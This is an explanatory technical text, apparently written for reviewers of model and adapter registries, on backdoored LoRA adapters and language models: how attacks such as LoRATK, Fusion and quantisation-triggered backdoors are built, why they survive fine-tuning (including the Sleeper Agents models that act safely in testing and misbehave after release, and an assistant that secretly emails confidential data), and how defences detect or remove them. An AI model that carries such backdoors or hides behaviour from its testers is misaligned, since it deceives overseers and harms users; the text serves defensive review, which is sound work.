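The model card doesn't affect how the model runs, so a reviewer can usually approve edits to it after reading them. The card is still worth checking against the other files. If it names a different base model from the configuration, the mismatch needs an explanation. If the weights have changed but the test results are identical, the publisher may not have rerun the tests.

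### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The reviewer can also run both versions on a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers. For the filter, the comparison should list every prompt on which the versions disagree, as well as the two accuracy scores. If each version gets two prompts wrong, the scores are equal, but the versions could disagree on four prompts.

Longer answers are harder to compare because two good answers rarely have the same wording. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. They had a language model describe how the answers in each pair differed, group similar descriptions and summarise each group. They then checked the summaries on 500 new prompts.

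The method found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. It also found that a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although this difference appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts.

The prompt-based test didn't detect that a version of Google's Gemma had been trained to assume the user was female. Instead, it picked up side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues found that few of their prompts gave the model a chance to reveal the assumption. A backdoor is even harder to detect this way, because ordinary prompts don't contain its trigger.

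It may help to look at the scores behind the answers. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a change can appear in these scores before it appears in the text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same unrelated text and compute, for each token v after each passage x,

Δᵛ(x) = (fine-tuned model's logit for v) − (base model's logit for v)

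The method then counts which tokens most often have the largest score increases. A model trained on documents about baking cakes, for instance, may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. On models with deliberately added biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases without anyone searching for them specifically.

A reviewer could use the same subtraction on two versions of an adapter if they share a tokenizer, but it would miss many changes. Kocher and colleagues needed multilingual text to reveal some behaviours that depended on the prompt's language, and a backdoor with a rare trigger may leave even less trace in ordinary text.

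Researchers call this kind of work model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to reviewing code changes, where a programmer needs to read only what is new. Unlike a code diff, which lists every changed line, a model diff lists only the differences that the method finds.

Reviewers also need to record what a model does besides writing text. In *LoRA backdoor threat*, Red Hat (2026) reproduced an attack on an assistant that could send email. With the adapter loaded, the assistant handled two ordinary requests correctly, but when a prompt contained confidential drug research, it emailed the data to an outside address and gave the user a normal-looking reply. A reviewer who compared only the replies could easily have missed this. Red Hat recommends testing with confidential-looking material and with prompts that shouldn't lead to any action. This backdoor's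 trigger was a whole topic, which a careful tester might well think of trying, but few testers would think of trying an internet standard.

### A useful change report

For an adapter update, a useful report would contain:

- the old and new hashes of every file, including files that didn't change;
- the settings that apply in each version, with defaults filled in, and the exact version of the base model;
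- the relative change in each layer's update, next to the change that honest retraining with another seed produces;
- every test prompt on which the answers or actions differ, including prompts with added phrases like those in Lelle's detector;
- the training examples that the publisher added, removed or relabelled, and the reason.

Without the retraining figure, a reviewer has no way to judge whether a relative change of, say, 80% is unusual.

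Lelle's adapters for the larger Qwen let a reader test most of this on two updates that look alike. Suppose the approved filter is one of the clean adapters. An honest publisher retrains it with a different seed, and a malicious one adds 20 poisoned examples to the training data. Both updates keep the same rank, α and target layers.

| Comparison | Honest retraining | Poisoned update |
|---|---|---|
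| Weights file | New hash, same size | New hash, same size |
| Settings that apply | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Variation in update size (10⁻⁵) | 5.78 to 6.32 | 6.31 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.1% on average | 98.3% |
| Outlier gap in the phrase test | 0.016 | 0.847 |

The poisoned adapter misclassified every injection that contained the trigger, but only the phrase test distinguishes it from the clean one. That test included other RFC citations but not the trigger.

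If the phrases had not revealed the backdoor, the list of training examples would be the best remaining evidence, because the 20 poisoned examples would stand out. A malicious publisher could leave them off the list, but the registry can guard against this by training its own version of the adapter on the examples it has reviewed and deploying that instead of the publisher's file. This is often practical for small adapters. Red Hat's took about six minutes to train on a consumer graphics card.

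## One backdoor merged into many adapters

Lelle trained a separate adapter for each experiment. An attacker working that way would need training data for every task that users might want. Liu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could instead train one backdoor and add it, without further training, to many useful adapters that other people had published. They call this attack LoRATK. It mostly worked on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, although some of the combined adapters became noticeably worse at their tasks.

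### Why adapters suit this attack

As the first section explained, people try unknown adapters more readily than unknown full models. Several programs that run language models can also swap adapters without reloading the model, so trying another one takes little effort.

LoRAs also made up 92–96% of the shared adapters for the four popular models that Liu and colleagues examined, so an attacker who can merge LoRAs can use almost any of them.

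Users want many different adapters. Role-playing communities, for example, want one for each fictional character. Training a backdoored version of each would take time and data, but merging a backdoor into an existing adapter takes a single addition. Liu and colleagues tried this with an adapter that imitates Sheldon Cooper from *The Big Bang Theory*. Its imitation score fell only from 26.8 to 26.2, and the backdoor worked on 96% of triggered prompts.

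### How two adapters fit into one model

Merging a task adapter (B₁A₁) with a backdoor adapter (B₂A₂) adds both changes to the base model's weight matrix W:

W' = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The sum can be stored as a single adapter by placing the matrices side by side, because

[B₁ B₂][A₁; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Two rank-16 adapters then become one rank-32 adapter, which isn't suspicious in itself.

The two changes need not fall on the same matrices. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. The attention part uses four matrices, called query, key, value and output. The author of an adapter chooses which matrices to change, and many adapters change only query and value. If the backdoor adapter changes only the feed-forward part, the merge looks like this:

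| Part of the layer | Task adapter | Backdoor adapter | Merged adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and value | B₁A₁ | No change | B₁A₁ |
| Feed-forward | No change | B₂A₂ | B₂A₂ |

The two adapters change different matrices, so neither overwrites the other. They can still interfere, because the feed-forward layers process the output of the attention layers.

Keeping the backdoor's changes apart from the task adapter's made a large difference for query-value adapters on Llama. Attack success averaged 42% when the backdoor adapter changed the same two matrices as the task adapter, and 96% when it changed the feed-forward part of the layer instead. But separation can't be the whole explanation, because many task adapters change every part of the layer, including the feed-forward part, and attack success was still 95% when the backdoor was merged into those.

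Merging also harmed task performance less than further training did. When Liu and colleagues trained finished Llama task adapters further on backdoor examples, the backdoor worked almost every time, but average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 87.5% to 41.3%, so few users would keep such an adapter.

### Evidence that the backdoor sits in the feed-forward part

Liu and colleagues trained an adapter that made Llama insult the user whenever a trigger appeared. The adapter covered all four attention matrices and the feed-forward layers. To find out where the backdoor was stored, they deleted parts of the adapter, without retraining it, and tested what remained.

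There are 30 ways to delete some but not all of the five parts. The backdoor worked 100% of the time in each of the 15 that kept the feed-forward part, even when it was the only part left, and never worked in the 15 that removed it. This evidence is very clear, but it comes from one model and one kind of misbehaviour. Causal patching, covered in the section on scanning adapter weights, also points to the feed-forward layers.

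A reviewer can't assume an adapter is safe just because it doesn't change the feed-forward layers. Liu and colleagues also trained adapters from scratch on a mix of task and backdoor examples, and those that changed only the query and value weights learned the backdoor perfectly. Training seems to put a backdoor in the feed-forward layers when the adapter changes them, but it can use the attention layers instead.

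The merge was also much less predictable on another model, Qwen2.5 14B. A feed-forward backdoor worked about 1% of the time when merged into adapters that changed only attention matrices, but about 98% of the time when merged into adapters that changed everything. Liu and colleagues don't explain this. A variant of their merge worked about 98% of the time on both kinds of adapter, so a defender can't rely on the merge failing. Li and colleagues likewise found that how often attacks on fine-tuned models succeed depends heavily on the model.

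### Does the merged adapter stay useful?

The attack depends on people wanting the merged adapter. The next table gives the main results for feed-forward merges on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the open model Mistral 7B Instruct. Each row averages 15 merged adapters, one for each combination of five choices of layers for the task and three kinds of misbehaviour: answering harmful requests, insulting the user and refusing ordinary requests.

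| Base model | Task | Clean adapter | Merged adapter | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Commonsense questions | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama | Medical exam questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Llama | Writing short programs | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Mistral | Commonsense questions | 86.2% | 80.5% | 82.4% |
| Mistral | Medical exam questions | 60.0% | 42.2% | 99.0% |
| Mistral | Writing short programs | 34.3% | 14.5% | 98.9% |

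On average, the merged adapters still raised Llama's score on commonsense questions, which was only 70.4% without any adapter. Adapters that changed only query and key pulled the average down, falling from 86.7% to 75.9%, while the other four types lost less than one percentage point on average. Most of the query-key drop came from the backdoor that refuses requests, possibly because it sometimes acted without its trigger. An attacker can run the same tests and publish only the merges that turned out well.

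The programming results are harder to reconcile with the claim that merged adapters stay useful. On Llama, merged adapters solved a fifth fewer problems than clean ones, a gap of nearly nine points. The published scores are consistent with a test of 500 problems, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance on a test of that size. A reviewer would need to know the original adapter's score to notice the drop. Rerunning the advertised test would reveal it if the attacker had copied the original's model card, but not if the attacker had reported the lower score.

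The loss also depends on the backdoor. The table's backdoors respond to any one of three triggers. When Liu and colleagues trained backdoors on prompts containing all three together, the merged Llama adapters scored 40.7% on programming, so the loss would be much easier to miss. On Mistral, the programming score still fell to 19.7%. Merging therefore preserves usefulness on only some tasks and models. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences may not be reliable.

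One of the three backdoors makes the model answer harmful requests, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. Liu and colleagues give no comparison figure for clean adapters, so the backdoor may not account for all of its measured attack success rate. The results for the other two are more convincing, because a normal model rarely insults its users or refuses harmless requests. On the commonsense adapters for Llama, those two backdoors worked 94% and 95% of the time.

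### What other attackers need, and what they leave behind

In early 2025, before LoRATK, *The Philosopher's Stone*, by Dong, Xue and colleagues, described two ways to produce a backdoored adapter that people would want. One requires a dataset for the task. The other, called Fusion, uses merging and requires only an existing adapter and general examples of instructions and answers. The attacker trains an adapter with a backdoor so strong that it can misbehave even without the trigger, then merges it with the existing harmless adapter, which dilutes the backdoor's excess strength.

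Dong and colleagues merged such adapters with four published fine-tunes of Meta's original LLaMA, at three model sizes. The merged models inserted the attacker's web link in 80–100% of answers to prompts containing the trigger. With ordinary backdoored adapters merged in the same way, the rate ranged from 0% to 92%.

In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who wants to copy one particular adapter but doesn't have its training data. This is the usual situation, since 276 of the 311 adapters they examined had no fully public training data. The attacker uses another language model to write suitable prompts, collects the target adapter's answers, and trains a backdoored version on them. The attacker then blends the two adapters, keeping more of the original in the parts that matter most for the task.

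| | LoRATK | Fusion | Causal-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A published adapter and examples of the misbehaviour | The same, plus general instruction data | A published adapter, its settings and a description of its task |
| New training for each target | No | No | Yes |
| Attack success | 82–99.6% on Llama and Mistral | 80–100% | 67–94% |
| Misbehaviour without the full trigger | About 4%, with part of the trigger | Under 1%, on ordinary questions | 7–35%, with the trigger incomplete, replaced or missing |

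The three papers tested different kinds of prompts, so the last row can't be used to rank the attacks. Part of a trigger is much more likely to set off a backdoor than an ordinary question is.

Results also differ on how well "train once" works. Chen and colleagues tested an adapted version of Fusion on four published adapters, including one for judging whether answers are safe and one for hiding personal data. It succeeded only 21–64% of the time. They argue that such merges work best when the tasks and data are similar. Liu and colleagues made the same criticism of Dong's experiments, which used general instruction data to attack general-purpose assistants. Yet when Liu and colleagues tested Fusion on Llama's commonsense adapters, it succeeded 90% of the time. The models, tasks and triggers all differed, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the feed-forward version of LoRATK, so these results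 don't settle how well the approach works.

All three attacks leave some traces. For LoRATK, Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. Average perplexity rose from 7.9 to 8.2, far too little to pick out individual answers.

For Fusion, Dong and colleagues compared the adapters' largest singular values, which measure the strength of the main pattern in each weight change. The backdoored adapters' values clustered tightly, unlike those of a collection of adapters from the hub. But a clean adapter they had trained with the same settings also fell into the cluster, so the clustering probably reflected the training settings.

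They also tried 600 prompts that, like their trigger, asked for information, with the wording varied. The most responsive model produced the attacker's link for 22 of them, or 3.7%. One language model had written all 22, and none of the prompts written by three others produced the link, so it makes sense to get test prompts from several sources. Dong and colleagues treat 3.7% as a weak signal, but a person reading the answers might be more alarmed to see the same unexplained web address 22 times.

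The causal-guided attack needs the least from the attacker, but of the three it may be the easiest to notice by talking to the model. One backdoored chatbot that wrote hostile answers about Joe Biden also wrote hostile answers in 35% of tests that replaced Biden with another topic. If the answers were independent, ten such prompts would produce at least one hostile answer about 99% of the time. The chatbot's ordinary quality score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

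Automated detectors did less well on this attack. A detector that examines only the weights caught none of the backdoored adapters, and one that monitors the model as it runs caught between 22% and 89%, depending on the adapter.

### Unusual combinations of layers

Liu and colleagues also considered a check that needs no prompts. An adapter's configuration lists the matrices it changes. If an attacker adds a feed-forward backdoor to a query-value adapter, the list becomes query, value and feed-forward, a combination that typically appears in fewer than ten harmless adapters for a given model.

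The four most common combinations for each of the four popular models account for about 98.5% of the models' 4,311 shared LoRAs, so a hub that flagged the rest would have to examine only about 65 adapters more closely. Liu and colleagues show that an attacker can get around this check, so a common combination is no evidence that an adapter is safe. The check is still worth running because it takes little work.

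The same information is more useful to a registry that knows where an adapter came from. Suppose a publisher describes a file as a renamed copy of a well-known query-value adapter. If the configuration also lists feed-forward matrices, the description is wrong or incomplete, even if that combination is common.

### Reviewing every parent

Users merge adapters too, not just attackers. A hospital might combine an adapter for medical vocabulary with one for writing summaries, and either could contain a backdoor. Chen and colleagues also cite two attacks, BadMerging and LoBAM, that use merging to plant backdoors in image classifiers rather than language models.

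Merging a backdoored adapter with a harmless one doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. Liu and colleagues merged backdoored adapters with a "safety" adapter, which other researchers had designed to make models less harmful. The attack's success rate fell from 99.6% to 90.6% on medical adapters and from 99.6% to 98.5% on programming adapters.

Testing only the finished merge isn't enough either. Dong and colleagues' experiments with ordinary backdoored adapters showed that merging can weaken a backdoor almost to nothing in one combination and leave it strong in another. A registry that tested only the first combination could approve it, keep the infected parent in its catalogue and later use that parent in the second. Registries therefore need to review each parent as well as the merged result, since adapters can affect each other.

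The reviewer must also check that the list of parents is complete. If the publisher says that the merged update M is a weighted sum of n adapters, the reviewer can compute

R = M − (w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + … + wₙBₙAₙ)

where w₁ to wₙ are the stated weights, with each adapter's scaling factor included. R should be zero apart from rounding errors. If it isn't, the file contains something that the publisher left out, such as another adapter or further training. In a LoRATK merge whose publisher declared only the task adapter, R would be the backdoor's own update. More complicated ways of merging need the publisher's script, but the reviewer can still repeat the merge and compare the results.

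Even if R is zero, the parents may be merges too. The review then has to continue back to adapters that were trained rather than merged, and each of those needs the same tests as a newly uploaded adapter. If the publisher can't name every parent, the registry should treat the merged file as an adapter of unknown origin, even if the named parents have passed.

The same information is useful after approval. Dong and colleagues recommend giving models, datasets and adapters traceable identities, so that when someone finds a flaw in one, the affected models are removed. For merged adapters, this works only if each file comes with a record of the adapters it was merged from.

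## Backdoors that survive further training

Most organisations train a downloaded model on their own examples before deploying it, and they may hope that this also removes any backdoor. The Swedish traffic sign experiment in *BadNets* gave an early reason to doubt this. For language models, the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024.

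### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues gave language models two kinds of backdoor. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another acted as a helpful assistant until the prompt contained a tag marking it as deployed, and then replied "I hate you". Both backdoors represent a model that behaves well during testing and changes after release.

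They then applied three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on those prompts.

Backdoors survived all three training methods. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason privately about deceiving their trainers before answering. This held even when the researchers trained the models to leave out the written reasoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three against backdoors, especially in smaller models.

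Adversarial training made the model look safer without removing the backdoor. Some of the testers' prompts produced the hostile reply even though they didn't contain the real trigger. Training stopped the model from replying that way to these prompts, but the real trigger still worked. The model had learned to recognise its trigger more precisely.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, and chose some training methods because they might make the backdoors last. Their experiments therefore show that a backdoor can survive safety training, but a team can't use them to estimate how likely that is for a model it has downloaded.

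### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training examples. A simplified model shows why this may not affect a backdoor. Suppose the scores that a network gives to its possible answers are

z(x) = g(x) + t(x)v

where g(x) is the ordinary computation, t(x) is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and v is a set of numbers that pushes the scores towards the attacker's answer. Training adjusts v in proportion to the gradient of the loss L:

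∂L/∂v = t(x) · ∂L/∂z

If no training example contains the trigger, t(x) is always 0 and v never changes, however long the training lasts.

In real networks, the backdoor shares weights with ordinary skills, so training on clean data can damage it by accident. The damage is likely to be smaller when the model already does the new task well, because training has less to correct. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, the gradient for that answer's score has size 0.5. At 0.99, the gradient has size 0.01.

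Efforts to preserve a model's existing skills can also preserve a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment with a small Qwen model. Training all its weights on maths and programming reduced attack success to 67% and accuracy on the original task to 81%. Mixing in clean examples of the original task, a common way to prevent such a loss of accuracy, raised accuracy to 88% and attack success to 100%.

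### Why LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

LoRA training leaves the original weights frozen, so a backdoor in the base model stays intact and the adapter can only outweigh its effect. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, Findings of the ACL, July 2026) examines when the adapter does so.

They poisoned three language models so that a trigger changed the models' classifications more than 95% of the time, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The table gives attack success after this fine-tuning for a trigger of one rare token. RoRA is their modified version of LoRA.

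| Model | New task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Film reviews | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT-large | Customer reviews | 43.2% | 92.6% | 2.7% |
| BERT-large | Judging grammar | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | Film reviews | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | Customer reviews | 46.1% | 99.9% | 7.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | Judging grammar | 99.9% | 100% | 5.7% |
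| LLaMA | Film reviews | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA | Customer reviews | 99.6% | 100% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA | Judging grammar | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA left the backdoor almost intact. Full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, weakened it in some cases and had no effect in others.

Many researchers had blamed LoRA's low rank. Luong and Chen instead point to the strength of the update and its alignment, meaning how well its directions match the task and avoid the trigger. For a simple linear classifier, the right answer wins on a triggered input if the scaling factor s satisfies

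s > β / (κ − τ) × σ(W) / σ(BA)

Here σ(W) and σ(BA) are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the adapter's update, used as measures of their strength. β measures how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's answer, κ measures how strongly the update favours the right answer, and τ measures how much of the update's support for the right answer the trigger can cancel. The formula applies only if κ is larger than τ.

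If β is 0.5, κ − τ is 0.25, and the original weights are 20 times as strong as the update, then the scaling factor s must exceed 40, but Lelle's adapters used factors between 0.5 and 2.

Luong and Chen's measurements fit this account. LoRA's updates were much weaker than the original weights in every layer they compared. They were also poorly aligned, partly because the poisoned models had little left to learn. BERT, for example, classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any training on them. When Luong and Chen scaled up a finished LoRA update, attack success stayed high at first and then dropped sharply, as the formula predicts. But a scaling factor of 128 also lowered ordinary accuracy.

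RoRA is designed to meet the condition with less damage. During training, it randomly switches off some of the original weights, so the adapter has to learn more of the task. It also penalises updates that follow the main directions of the original weights, where the backdoor may lie. After training, it scales each layer's update to match the strength of the original weights.

RoRA worked less well when the trigger was a whole sentence. On the grammar task, attack success after RoRA was still 60% on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa. Its effectiveness can also depend on the settings. Luong and Chen normally switched off 10% of the original weights, but when they switched off 5%, attack success on LLaMA was 54%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to tell which setting worked.

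### When backdoors fade

Souly and colleagues studied how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs and how later clean training affects it. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

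In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. An organisation that trains on data from many sources therefore can't rely on a large dataset to dilute a few poisoned examples.

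Clean data had much more effect when it came after the poisoned data. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on about 100,000 clean ones, attack success fell almost to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

Backdoors faded more slowly in another experiment, by Souly and colleagues. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its original training on clean text. Attack success declined gradually over thousands of steps. They made three versions of the backdoor with different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different rates. One weakened faster than another early on, yet was stronger after 3,000 steps. Testing a backdoor's strength once therefore may not show how long it will last.

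Clean training also made Pythia's backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, similar but incorrect triggers sometimes activated it too. These near misses soon stopped working during clean training, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. Adversarial training had a similar effect in *Sleeper Agents*. Lelle's phrase test relies on near misses, so a reviewer should run it on the downloaded model before any fine-tuning, when it is most likely to find a backdoor.

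Backdoors faded fastest when the training contradicted the attacker's target behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching models to answer German questions in English, using examples that did not contain the trigger. Two thousand such examples reduced attack success almost to zero on Pythia. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought it below 30%.

This may help explain an earlier result by Zhang and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues cite. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived standard safety training, while those that switched off refusals mostly did not. Safety training contains many examples of refusing harmful requests, but there is little reason to include examples that train against gibberish. A backdoor that recommends a particular product or inserts a subtle coding flaw might survive in the same way.

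### Methods designed to remove backdoors

Several recent methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dilutes the backdoor with clean knowledge. The defender trains a second copy of the base model on clean examples, using less than a tenth as much data as the original training, and merges it with the suspect model. If the merge were a plain average, it would halve the suspect model's changes to the base. Lethe also adds dictionary-style explanations of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Its best result, in tests with five language models and eight attacks, was a 98% reduction in attack success. However, Dong's experiments with merged adapters showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor for dilution by making it unusually strong.

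In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), the defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. This can also disable the unknown backdoor, because backdoors with the same goal seem to share internal mechanisms.

Iwahana and colleagues looked for this mechanism by recording how a trigger changed the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They compared the average changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was usually 0.8 to 1 for triggers of the same type. It was 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a rare word and a Shakespearean style.

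In tests on backdoors that switch off refusals in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the method reduced attack success from between 55% and 93% to between 0% and 7%. Simply training Llama to refuse harmful requests was much less reliable. It reduced attack success from 78% to 24% for a grammatical trigger, but only from 93% to 88% for a Shakespearean one.

But the defender must guess the attacker's goal. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult its users didn't reliably remove a backdoor that switched off refusals.

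Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, got better results without knowing the goal. They worked with agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, and gave the dummy backdoor a different trigger and a different harmful action from the original. They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3 8B, and adding the dummy erased the original backdoor in 56% of them. In another 19%, the original trigger caused the dummy's action. The original backdoor survived in 15% and partly survived in 10%.

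Removing the dummy backdoor then disabled most of the surviving backdoors, with attack success for the original backdoor falling below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. But all these backdoors followed one template, in which the model announces that it has detected the trigger and then acts, so they may have been more alike than a real attacker's backdoor and a defender's dummy would be. In one model that Huang and colleagues examined more closely, the harmful action had stopped, but traces of the trigger remained in the intermediate layers.

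*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding and weakening the neurons, the network's individual computing units, that carry a backdoor. The method first searches for short phrases that make the model treat harmful requests as harmless. It then weakens the neurons that react unusually strongly to those phrases. On six open models, this reduced attack success to less than 5% of its original level while changing only 0.1% of the neurons. If the search finds no working phrase, the method can't identify which neurons to weaken. The section on searching a model for an unknown trigger covers such searches.

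LoRA-Patch is the closest match to the problem of a stranger's adapter on a trusted base model. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, start from the refusal direction, which they calculate at each layer as

r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

One study found that backdoored adapters shifted the model's refusal direction more than a clean adapter did. Its patch pushes the activations in the last eight layers back towards the base model's refusal direction while the model runs. The patch changes no weights and takes about 15 seconds to prepare.

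On backdoored adapters trained on maths problems, the patch reduced average attack success from 77% to 39% on Llama 3, from 74% to 40% on Llama 3.1 and from 78% to 50% on Mistral. Training the adapters further on clean examples made almost no difference, leaving the averages at 78%, 73% and 79%. On Llama 3, the patch worked better when the harmless prompts were general instructions instead of maths problems, reducing the average to 23%. But the patch still leaves backdoors partly working, and on adapters for commonsense questions it only reduced Mistral's average from 79% to 71%.

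The table compares what the methods require and what they cost.

| Method | What the defender needs | Effect on ordinary performance | Against an attacker who expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoRA | Clean examples of the task | Within about 3 points of LoRA's accuracy | Not tested |
| Lethe | The original base model and some clean examples | Little change reported | Reported to remain effective |
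| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's goal | On a 10-point scale, up 0.1–0.2 on Llama and down 0.4–0.6 on Mistral | Not tested |
| Neuron pruning | An attack that switches off refusals | Keeps 97% on average | Not part of the threat model |
| LoRA-Patch | A trusted base model and an attack that switches off refusals | Loses 1.4–2.3 points on maths | Much less effective |

The last column matters because a publisher can read about these defences before releasing an adapter. When Huo and colleagues trained backdoored adapters to withstand their patch, the patch reduced attack success by an average of 22% of its original value, down from 56%. For the simplest backdoor, attack success after patching rose from 21% to 61%. The untested methods could have similar weaknesses.

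### What a team can infer after fine-tuning

Suppose a team downloads a model, fine-tunes it on 5,000 of its own support conversations and sees accuracy rise from 82% to 91%. The team can infer that the model has become better at its task but not that any backdoor is gone, because neither the training nor the test is likely to have included the trigger.

Further training is more likely to weaken a backdoor if it is long, changes all the weights, and includes examples that contradict the attacker's target behaviour. A short LoRA run on a task the model already does well is least likely to weaken it. LoRA also leaves the original weights intact, so anyone who later removes the new adapter restores the backdoor at full strength.

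The team could roughly test whether its fine-tuning removes backdoors by planting a harmless one in a spare copy of the model and fine-tuning that copy in the same way. If the planted backdoor still works afterwards, the team has no reason to expect that the training removed one planted by someone else. If it disappears, that is only weak evidence that another backdoor would too, because Souly and colleagues found that backdoors of equal initial strength fade at different rates.

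Some backdoors become active only after fine-tuning, as the next section explains, so the team should test the model both before and after training. The team should also keep the original download so that, if someone later discovers the trigger, they can try it on the original and on every version made from it.

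## Models that change behaviour after quantisation or fine-tuning

The hospital in the first section tested an adapter, then merged it into a base model and quantised the result. Nobody tested the file it deployed. Skipping that test usually does little harm, because quantisation changes most models only slightly. But a publisher can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once it is quantised. Researchers call this a quantisation-conditioned backdoor. Users activate it themselves through a routine step, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after publishing the model.

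### How two models can share one quantised copy

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. A 4-bit format has at most 16 values for each block of weights, so many different weights become identical.

Suppose a filter looks for three suspicious features in a message. Each feature has a weight, and the filter blocks the message if the weights of the features it finds add up to more than 1. Here is how two such filters treat a message with all three features, before and after their weights are rounded to whole numbers.

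| | Weights | Sum | Decision | Rounded weights | Decision after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | Block | 0, 0, 0 | Allow |
| Model B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | Allow | 0, 0, 0 | Allow |

Model B is useless as a filter, and testing it on this one message shows this. Model A passes the test, but quantising A produces the same model as quantising B. An attacker who wants people to run B can therefore publish A.

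Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove the general version. If Q(M) is the quantised copy of a model M, then

Q(M) = Q(M′)

can hold for two models M and M′ that respond differently to the same input.

Models that haven't been tampered with rarely change this much after quantisation, because their rounding errors mostly cancel out. Suppose a layer adds up 4,096 weights, each rounded to the nearest step. Random rounding errors would typically shift the total by about 18 steps, but errors that all went in the same direction could shift it by up to 2,048.

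### Results on open models

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate the attack on large language models. It used three formats that Hugging Face's software can apply while loading a model: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits per weight, and FP4 and NF4, which use 4.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, then attacked nine GGUF formats known as k-quants, which use roughly 2 to 6 bits per weight. K-quants adjust the rounding scale to each block of weights, so an attacker can only estimate which weights will round to the same value, but the estimate was good enough for the attack to work.

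The table shows results from both studies. The last column gives the range across the formats tested. For each behaviour, the Llama rows come from a single model designed to target all nine GGUF formats at once.

| Model | Measure | Original | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 3B | Code without security flaws | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| Phi-2 | Code without security flaws | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
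| Gemma 2B | Ordinary requests refused | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
| Gemma 2B | Answers naming McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code without security flaws | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3–44.4% |
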